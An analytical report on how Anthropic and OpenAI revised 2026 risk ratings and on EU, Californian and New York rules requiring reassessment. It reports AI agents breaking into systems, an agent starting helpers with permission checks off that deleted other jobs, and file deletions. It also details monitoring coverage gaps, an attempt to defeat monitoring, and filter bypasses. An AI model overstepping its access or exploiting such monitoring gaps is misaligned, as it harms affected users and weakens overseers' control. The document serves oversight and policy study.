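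In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the label. According to The Next Web, the company changed the label in August, although it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old one. Someone who followed only the labels would have missed the April increase and might have overestimated the importance of the August change.

Anthropic had also changed which risk it was rating. In February, it included catastrophes that begin with a model's innocent mistakes in a high-stakes setting. In April, it excluded "honest mistakes", and it did so again in August, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The August rating is higher than February's even though it covers fewer causes of catastrophe.

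### Why the label changed in August

On 24 July, the day after it began searching its records for break-ins, Anthropic still rated the risk from Fable 5 as "very low" in the system card for Claude Opus 5. It published a revised rating three weeks later, before it had read the transcripts of the UK institute's incident (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

The decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The disagreement is public only because Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code, and published its review. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the section as candid and largely faithful, but also "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. It also objected that Anthropic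 had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without fixing the problems. Mythos 5 acknowledged that a Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Claude models, but no outsider had as much access.

Anthropic said it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty after the recent incidents, but Mowshowitz's criticism suggests a stronger reason. Much of the argument for "very low" assumes that the company would have noticed a seriously misaligned model, but it had missed the break-ins in its own tests. According to ai.rud.is, all the incidents that led to the new rating happened in a type of traffic where Anthropic's monitor read only 0.2% of requests. If the monitor picks requests at random, it has a 1 in 500 chance of reading a harmful act that takes a single request.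 It has a 63% chance of reading at least one request from an attack that takes 500, but it must also recognise that request as harmful. The incidents therefore weakened a premise of the argument for "very low", which makes "low" easier to defend. Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

Another case in the August report shows why logging coverage matters. An employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started helpers with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, which would make the deletion an honest mistake and put it outside the rated risk. But Anthropic has no record to check this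 against, and a deliberate deletion would have left just as little evidence.

### The filter gap

Anthropic also corrected a rating retrospectively. In February it rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", and listed filters that block dangerous answers among its main protections. In August it disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 those filters had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had produced roughly 133 million exchanges there. Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk at that time to "low".

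A software setting intended for internal use had switched off the filters' blocking and the record of what they would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped even an attacker with basic skills. Anthropic thought someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, a person paid to provoke harmful answers.

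To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from other contractors. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of conversations.

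That is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teamers, whose job would have been the best cover for an attacker. Only 30 of the 378 transcripts were read. All 30 were clean, but that is compatible with up to about 35 bad ones in the whole group, and reading the other 348 would not have taken long.

February's estimate was based on the assumption that a safeguard was working on all traffic, but for a large group of users it wasn't. The rating therefore needed correcting whether or not anyone had misused the models. Anthropic also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It already knew of another such issue on the same platforms. In April, after an outside tip, it had confirmed that a few contractors had used a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview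 without the biology filters. Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it.

### The survey behind the rating for automated research

Anthropic's February rating of "very low" for automated research rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests. METR obtained the survey questions, the most important of which was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.

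Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to ask what they meant, and concluded that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But checking only the higher answers corrects mistakes in just one direction, because an employee who misread the question and chose the lowest answer would have stayed in the count.

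METR also thought the survey's wording encouraged low answers. The opening line described the survey as a main input for "ruling out or in" the next level of danger, and the table with the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own trials with software developers had already made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

METR's review led to one clear correction. Anthropic had written that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, but one participant had never directly answered the question. METR proposed saying that one person had not answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to make that change, and wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another of the report with the expected corrections.

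### METR's reasons for accepting the rating

METR (2026) agreed with "very low" because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the February report.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this evidence could lower an estimate. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 could automate a field, and an 80% chance that, if it could, someone would have credibly reported it by then. The lack of reports lowers the 10% to about 2%. If METR's tests would have missed the ability only one time in ten, their results lower it further, to about 0.2%. If the chance of a report were 30% instead of 80%, the final figure would be about 0.8%. Both figures are far below 10%, and a catastrophe would require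 much more to go wrong than automation alone.

The 80% figure is plausible for most fields, because a university or start-up that had automated its research would have strong reasons to announce it. An AI company might keep such a success secret, and Anthropic treats AI research as the early warning for other fields. METR was somewhat less likely to miss a secret success because Anthropic shared results from its internal monitoring for signs of faster progress.

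METR's evidence supports its view of full automation better than its view of the whole risk. METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of partial automation, in which AI greatly speeds up research while people still choose its direction, but outsiders would also find it hard to detect such a speed-up from public reports. A catastrophe within a few months from partial automation by Opus 4.6 seems unlikely too.

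The argument depends on months of public use, so it can't be used at the time of release or for a model that stays inside the company. METR stated that its conclusion did not apply to Mythos Preview. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily for coding and other work but has no plans to release it. Model 2 is a harder case because there will be no public use to learn from.

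### Less confidence in August

By August, Anthropic was less sure about automated research because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The remaining measures gave different impressions of Model 2. It scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's general index of ability, a gap Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. It scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products, and the company thought its research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast.

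It isn't clear whether the rating itself changed, and the loss of confidence is better documented. A news article on Webull reports that Anthropic rated the risk "low" in August. The summary table in the February report listed it as "very low", so this looks like an increase. But elsewhere in that report Anthropic called the same risk "low for the time being", and ai.rud.is describes the August rating as unchanged.

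### Corrections in changelogs

Developers make many smaller corrections without changing a rating. Anthropic's changelog for the April assessment of Mythos Preview has four entries. One added page numbers. Another clarified that a deliberate attempt to defeat the company's monitoring had covered one key component, not the whole system. This small edit removes evidence a reader might have relied on, since the untested components could have been the weak ones.

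The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a more visible error. Its summary rated alignment risk "low" for 16 days, until Anthropic (2026) changed it to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the card. Seven weeks later, Anthropic adopted the "low" rating for different reasons. Without the changelog, the company would appear to have lowered its risk rating in June and raised it again in August.

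Outside review can also lead to corrections. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of the differences. This let readers see what had changed between the versions, which a single review of the final text would not have shown.

In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a new assessment for the new versions in ChatGPT and left the July one in force for the versions still in use elsewhere. The main ratings, which cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and the ability to improve AI, did not change. But on OpenAI's hard test for sexual content, the share of acceptable answers fell from 97.0% with the previous ChatGPT model to 91.4% with the new Sol. OpenAI applied an extra filter outside the model to keep graphic material from users. Because the model itself behaved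 worse but the safeguards were stronger, the test score alone can't show whether users were more at risk.

OpenAI also published its first set of tests for users under 18. In difficult conversations about eating disorders, the new Sol gave acceptable answers 80.8% of the time, up from 63.5% for the previous model. OpenAI did not describe any difference on these tests as statistically significant, so the improvement is uncertain. The more useful change is that OpenAI now reports separate figures for a risk to teenagers.

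The update also gives scores for older models. These can differ from the scores OpenAI published at release, because OpenAI tested the latest versions of those models and had changed its tests and graders. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across cards. It does not print the original scores beside the new ones, so readers have to look through the earlier cards to find which results have changed.

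### Ratings without probabilities

Numerical probabilities would have made several of these revisions easier to understand. In February, Anthropic gave a figure for severity, saying it was most concerned about sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, but it gave no figure for how likely such sabotage was. If "very low" meant less than 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" meant between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the August change from "very low" to "low" could have been an increase from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 9,000, or from one in a million to 1 in 1,000.

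Risk ratings given in words are also hard to add up. Mowshowitz notices that Anthropic rates the risk from people deliberately training bad goals into a model as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low", whatever the other arguments showed. If the company had used numbers, it would probably have seen the problem when it added them up.

Anthropic could reply that nobody knows these probabilities and that a figure would look more precise than it is. That is a better reason to publish a wide range, such as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, than to publish no figure. Readers could also see from a range when a revision had only made the company less certain. According to ai.rud.is, the labels are the least interesting part of the report, and there is more value in the incident accounts, which are specific enough for someone to prove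 wrong. The accounts are surely more useful to an engineer who wants to fix a similar fault, but people who have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable still need the overall estimate.

### Thresholds that move

A company can also change the capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out such thresholds, lists its revisions since 2023. Several of them made a requirement narrower or less demanding.

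| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and survive independently now leads to more tests, and no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability would not need those safeguards |
| May 2025 | The stricter security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers don't depend on theft |
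| May 2026 | For new kinds of weapon, a model must "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, where earlier it had only to "significantly help" | The new wording follows the danger more closely |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research is not met if AI only keeps progress from slowing down | It should mark the start of runaway acceleration |

Suppose AI research would have slowed to half its previous speed without help from AI models, but their help kept it at that previous speed. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but this would not meet the threshold under the July wording. Anthropic argues that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. That distinction is reasonable, although a society that depends on AI for half its progress in AI has already changed substantially.

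The change to the threshold for new kinds of weapon matters more to the published ratings. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give extra help to well-resourced groups. By August, it thought that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the threshold as previously worded. The rating was "low" with substantial uncertainty in both reports, although the capability finding had become much more worrying. The new wording took effect on 26 May, two weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5.

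Anthropic may have had reasons to change the wording other than letting the model through. A threshold written before anyone has seen the relevant models will often be badly drawn, and Anthropic (2026) had complained in February that ruling out that a model had reached the automated research threshold took more subjective judgement than it liked. Mowshowitz accepts that a company must be able to loosen a rule, since otherwise it would never dare to write a strict one. But he thinks loosening a rule should require a much stronger justification when a model is about to cross the threshold. Anthropic could answer most of the criticism by assessing each new model under both the old and the new wording for at least one report.

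### Developers as their own judges

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve each risk report. The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Changing that threshold can therefore change when an outside review is required. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to demand a review, but it did not demand one for the August report.

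METR's review of the February report was voluntary, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but allowed it and removed nothing from the text. The review's severity suggests that METR did not feel very constrained, but readers would never have learned of a review that Anthropic had blocked. METR wants the company to be able to remove only sensitive details. METR has also tried an assessment that doesn't start from a developer's own argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents inside their companies.

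Critics also complain that the reports are out of date when they appear. The August report came out on the 14th and covered Anthropic's models and activities up to 15 July, the longest delay that the policy allows. It therefore left out Opus 5, which was released three weeks before the report. Anthropic chose to include the incidents that changed the misalignment rating, although they also came to light after 15 July. The company introduced the cut-off in July so that staff could examine a fixed period thoroughly without last-minute changes. The delay does little harm if Anthropic adds urgent news, as it did here, and covers new models in their system cards.

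The best defence of these reports is that they disclose so much that embarrasses the company. Mowshowitz had doubted they would be worthwhile and now thinks he was wrong. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them, so the report left him slightly more optimistic. The Next Web found that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. Readers who now rank Anthropic below a competitor that has disclosed nothing are treating the lack of disclosure as evidence that there were no failures, and would give every company a reason to search less for its own.

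### Whether ratings also come down

If a company's risk estimates are unbiased, it shouldn't expect new evidence to raise or lower them on average. Suppose it estimates a risk at 10% and sees a one in four chance of finding evidence that would raise the estimate to 25%. The other outcomes must then lower it to 5% on average, because 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%. A company that expects its estimate to rise on average should raise it now.

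All of Anthropic's substantive changes to its risk labels were increases. The only label it lowered was the misprint in June. The increases don't prove bias, because each report covers more capable models than the last, and the risk from Mythos 5 can be higher than the risk from Opus 4.6 without either rating being wrong. Reassessing an old model is the fairest test of bias. Anthropic did this for biological risk in February and raised its assessment. The trial with 153 novices gave it a reason to lower its estimate of how much models from 2025 help beginners, but it does not seem to have published a lower estimate.

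A rating of "very low" also leaves little room for a lower one, and a company that lowers a rating risks looking careless if something then goes wrong. Companies find it easier to relax a threshold or a filter than to lower a rating. Outsiders have less to lose, and METR's acceptance of "very low" is the clearest example of good news changing a judgement.

A precautionary increase is more informative if the company says what would reverse it. In September, Anthropic kept the "low" rating in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and gave the same reason as in August. UK AISI later found that Mythos 5.1 rarely attacked outsiders in simulations. This might justify a lower rating for that model, if the improvement over Mythos 5 doesn't come mainly from the model recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish its next risk report by mid-February 2027.

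## Rules that require an assessment to be revised

Anthropic chose to let the July break-ins affect its August rating, though its policy would have allowed it to leave them for the next report. Laws in the European Union, California and New York now remove some of that discretion, but they mostly require a company to report incidents to the authorities. Fewer rules require the company to revise its risk assessment.

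| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | What forces a new assessment | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | A serious incident, though only for the risks of that incident | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice, largest general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the risk; otherwise six months | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
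| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new or substantially modified model | The public sees release reports; the state sees incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | No incident trigger; a yearly review of the company's safety framework | A new state office |
| Anthropic's own policy | None | Three to six months; a much more capable or riskier model | The public, with redactions |

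### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Code of Practice explains how to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. Companies may use other means to show that they comply with the Act, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, while Meta refused to.

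The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to write a Model Report before they put a model on the EU market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The list is the more useful part for correcting an estimate, because the company has to say in advance what would change its mind. The company with the coding agent might write that its case depends on the confirmation prompt stopping at least 70% of wrongful deletions. If its logs later show that the prompt stops only 40%, the company can't easily dismiss the finding as unimportant.

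The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case has been materially undermined. The Code gives five examples:

- one of the listed conditions has come about;
- the model's abilities or tendencies have changed, for instance through further training or new tools;
- people are using the model in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
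- new developments suggest that the tests were a poor guide to real use, or that the assessment is materially inaccurate for some other reason.

These triggers cover most of the parts of a risk estimate, including exposure, which many reporting rules leave out. For example, an update could be required if customers start running the coding agent overnight, even if nothing has gone wrong. Because of the words "or a similar one", a break-in by one company's model can also require a competitor with a comparable model to review its own assessment, much as OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its records.

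The rule's weak point is its timing, because a company only has to finish an update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. It must then send the updated assessment to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it internally. A company that takes three months to approve an update would not break the five-day rule, although the AI Office could argue that three months was unreasonable. The rule is stricter when a company deliberately changes a model, because it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

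Even if no other rule requires a revision, a company must send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or counts as no riskier than a model already judged safe. Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. The AI Office receives the whole report, except for anything national security law forbids the company to share. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may be unable to follow a revision.

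These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The National Law Review confirms that the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not delay them.

### High-risk systems and the dates that moved

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. The start date moves from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the requirements now start on 2 August 2028.

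The amendment's effect on Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. Article 72 requires providers to monitor a high-risk system after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. The amendment postpones three sections of the Act, and neither article is in them. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists both as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting too.

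The bank's reading seems more workable because the rules that define high-risk systems are in one of the postponed sections, and a provider can hardly have duties for such systems before those rules apply. However, the literal text supports the earlier date, so a cautious provider would report serious incidents now.

Under the amendment, a company that makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The amendment also replaces a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance, due by 2 September 2027. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. An old system could therefore produce a good deal of evidence about its risks that no one has a duty to report under these articles.

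The high-risk rules would not cover most of the 2026 incidents with chatbots and coding agents, because a general coding assistant isn't normally a high-risk system. The Code matters more for those products.

### What the draft incident form asks

Article 73 gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk of the incident and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. OpenAI began changing Codex on the day it confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted files. A provider under Article 73 could still fix a fault that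 fast, but it would be wise to preserve the faulty version and notify the authorities beforehand.

The Commission published draft guidance and a draft reporting form for comment in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft. A provider must state on the form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act*, whether it has reviewed its risk assessment. If it has not, it must explain why no review was needed. If it has, it must give the results and say whether the assessment is still adequate.

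This question requires a company to address its old estimate, though the company can still tick "yes" without much thought. Asking for the estimate before and after the incident would make the form harder to answer carelessly. The form also leaves out exposure, since it asks how many users the incident affected but not how many people use the system.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new or substantially modified model. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers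 must also review their general safety frameworks every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

An incident doesn't trigger any of these duties. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, but the law doesn't require it to revise the report it published at release. The law also defines these incidents narrowly, as deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident would probably count only under the deception clause.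 Under the European Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough by itself to require a report within five days.

Outsiders also learn little from these reports, because California exempts them from its public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the reporting. When an incident falls under both states' laws, New York's deadline will in practice replace California's, because a company that has written a report for one state has little reason to withhold it from the other.

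### What companies require of themselves

Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. It also requires an extra analysis between reports after either of two events. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has already analysed in public. The other is a finding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

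Serious incidents and broken safeguards are not on that list. Anthropic says it will generally disclose changes to its safeguards in the next regular report. Because a report may leave out anything from the 30 days before publication, an incident just after the cut-off could stay out of the risk reports for about seven months. At least 200 employees see the full text of each report and can object to omissions that the public can't see.

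The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a new assessment for each new frontier model OpenAI plans to release. An existing model also needs one if OpenAI changes how it is deployed and the old assessment no longer reasonably applies. Releasing a model's weights would be such a change. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Under it, the company will update a safety case after release by making further attempts to break the safeguards and revising its view of the threats, but there is no deadline. OpenAI's plan to rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face incident would be a good opportunity to make incidents a trigger for reassessment.

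In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify risks they hadn't already listed, which are the risks that evidence after release is most likely to reveal. The median score for risk treatment, which includes monitoring results against thresholds set in advance, was 21%.

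The study scored only the commitments written in the frameworks, which can differ from what the companies do. For example, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts went well beyond what its policy required. The scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later and has revised it four times since. Still, written commitments matter most when they are inconvenient to keep. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but according to the study, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

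### Safety arguments that reopen themselves

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, proposes a way to make revision depend less on someone deciding when it is due. A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this model's risk is acceptable", into narrower claims, each with its own evidence. In other industries, engineers usually write the case before release and seldom update it, partly because updating it by hand is expensive. Cârlan and colleagues borrow two tools from self-driving cars. The first is a form of argument that software can check for consistency with the current system. The second is the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a threshold that shows when the claim may be false.

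The coding agent shows how one claim would work. The company's top claim is that the agent will cost customers no more than 15 working days of lost work a month. Below it are claims about the number of sessions, the rate of attempted deletions, the confirmation prompt and the average loss. Take the claim about the prompt:

1. The claim is that the prompt stops at least 80% of wrongful deletions.
2. The indicator is the share that gets through among 100 confirmed attempts, which staff check each month.
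3. The threshold is 30. If more than 30 get through, the claim reopens.
4. In March, staff find that 38 got through. The software marks the claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it.
5. The company recalculates the top claim. With a million sessions, 100 attempts and half a day lost per deletion, the expected loss is now 100 × 0.38 × 0.5 = 19 days, which is above the limit of 15.
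6. The company must repair the prompt, restrict the agent, or publish a new argument that 19 days is acceptable.

The threshold is above 20 because chance alone will often push the count a little higher. If the prompt really stops 80% of attempts, more than 30 will get through in fewer than 1% of months. If it stops only 60%, more than 30 will get through in over 97% of months. But if it stops 70%, the company has only about a 45% chance of noticing in any one month. Even if all its claims were true, a company with 20 independent indicators like this one would have at least one false alarm in about 11% of months. Someone has to investigate each false alarm, and staff who get too many will start to ignore them.

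Cârlan and colleagues applied their method to an existing template for arguing that a model's hacking abilities are not too dangerous. The example shows that the method can be written down for a serious risk, but not yet that it catches real problems sooner. They accept that the method can't ensure the original argument was right, which is a particular concern for the most serious harms. An indicator can trigger a review only of a claim that someone thought to write down. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the indicator also has to measure something indirect, such as a test score or the share of traffic that monitors read.

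Such indirect measures can still be valuable. If Anthropic had claimed that its biology filters cover all traffic, and had used the share of conversations with a filter result as an indicator, it would have seen the gap as soon as someone included the contractors' platforms in the count.

### Fixed schedules and event triggers

An event trigger requires a revision when there is new information to report. But the company usually decides whether the trigger has occurred, and "materially undermined" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An event trigger can also miss gradual changes. If the coding agent's failure rate rises by 10% a month, no single month's increase looks like an event, but after six months the rate is 77% higher. A fixed schedule requires the company to compare the current risk with its last published estimate even if nothing dramatic has happened.

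However, fixed schedules can take time away from other safety work. In October 2024, Anthropic extended its policy's interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made teams run tests often instead of running them thoroughly or improving them. While the Code was still a draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called six-monthly reports "not risk-based" and said they would divert safety engineers to redundant paperwork. It recommended updates only after major shifts in a model's risk.

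The final Code combines a regular schedule with a rule based on major shifts, which seems the best arrangement. The schedule covers slow changes that the other rule would miss, and the exceptions to the six-month rule answer much of the objection about paperwork. Anthropic's policy has a schedule but lacks a trigger for incidents, which would be easy to add.

### Short deadlines and accurate reports

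A company that must report within days will get some things wrong. Anthropic first reported its break-ins six days after finding them, and later had to correct both the number of incidents and the explanation. A rule requiring a full and final account within a week would have produced the same mistakes, and a company may be reluctant to correct what it has formally told a regulator.

But waiting for a complete explanation would have been worse, because the victims Anthropic reached didn't know that anyone had broken in. Under the Code, a company can report an incident before it knows the root cause. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The root cause can follow in later updates, which are due at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days after the company has resolved the incident. The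 draft form for high-risk systems also makes early reports safer to file, by stating that a report is not an admission that the system caused the harm and by letting a provider conclude later that the incident wasn't reportable.

A company could likewise raise a risk rating provisionally within days, say which part of the estimate is in doubt, and name a date for the full revision.

Another problem with the European deadlines is that they start only when the company becomes aware of an incident or of its model's part in it. The January break-in went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for months, and no deadline would have run during that time. A company that searches its records thoroughly will face more deadlines than one that doesn't, even if their models are equally safe. The Code requires signatories to follow press reports, research and incident databases, and to make it easy for users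 to report problems, so they can't just wait to hear about incidents.
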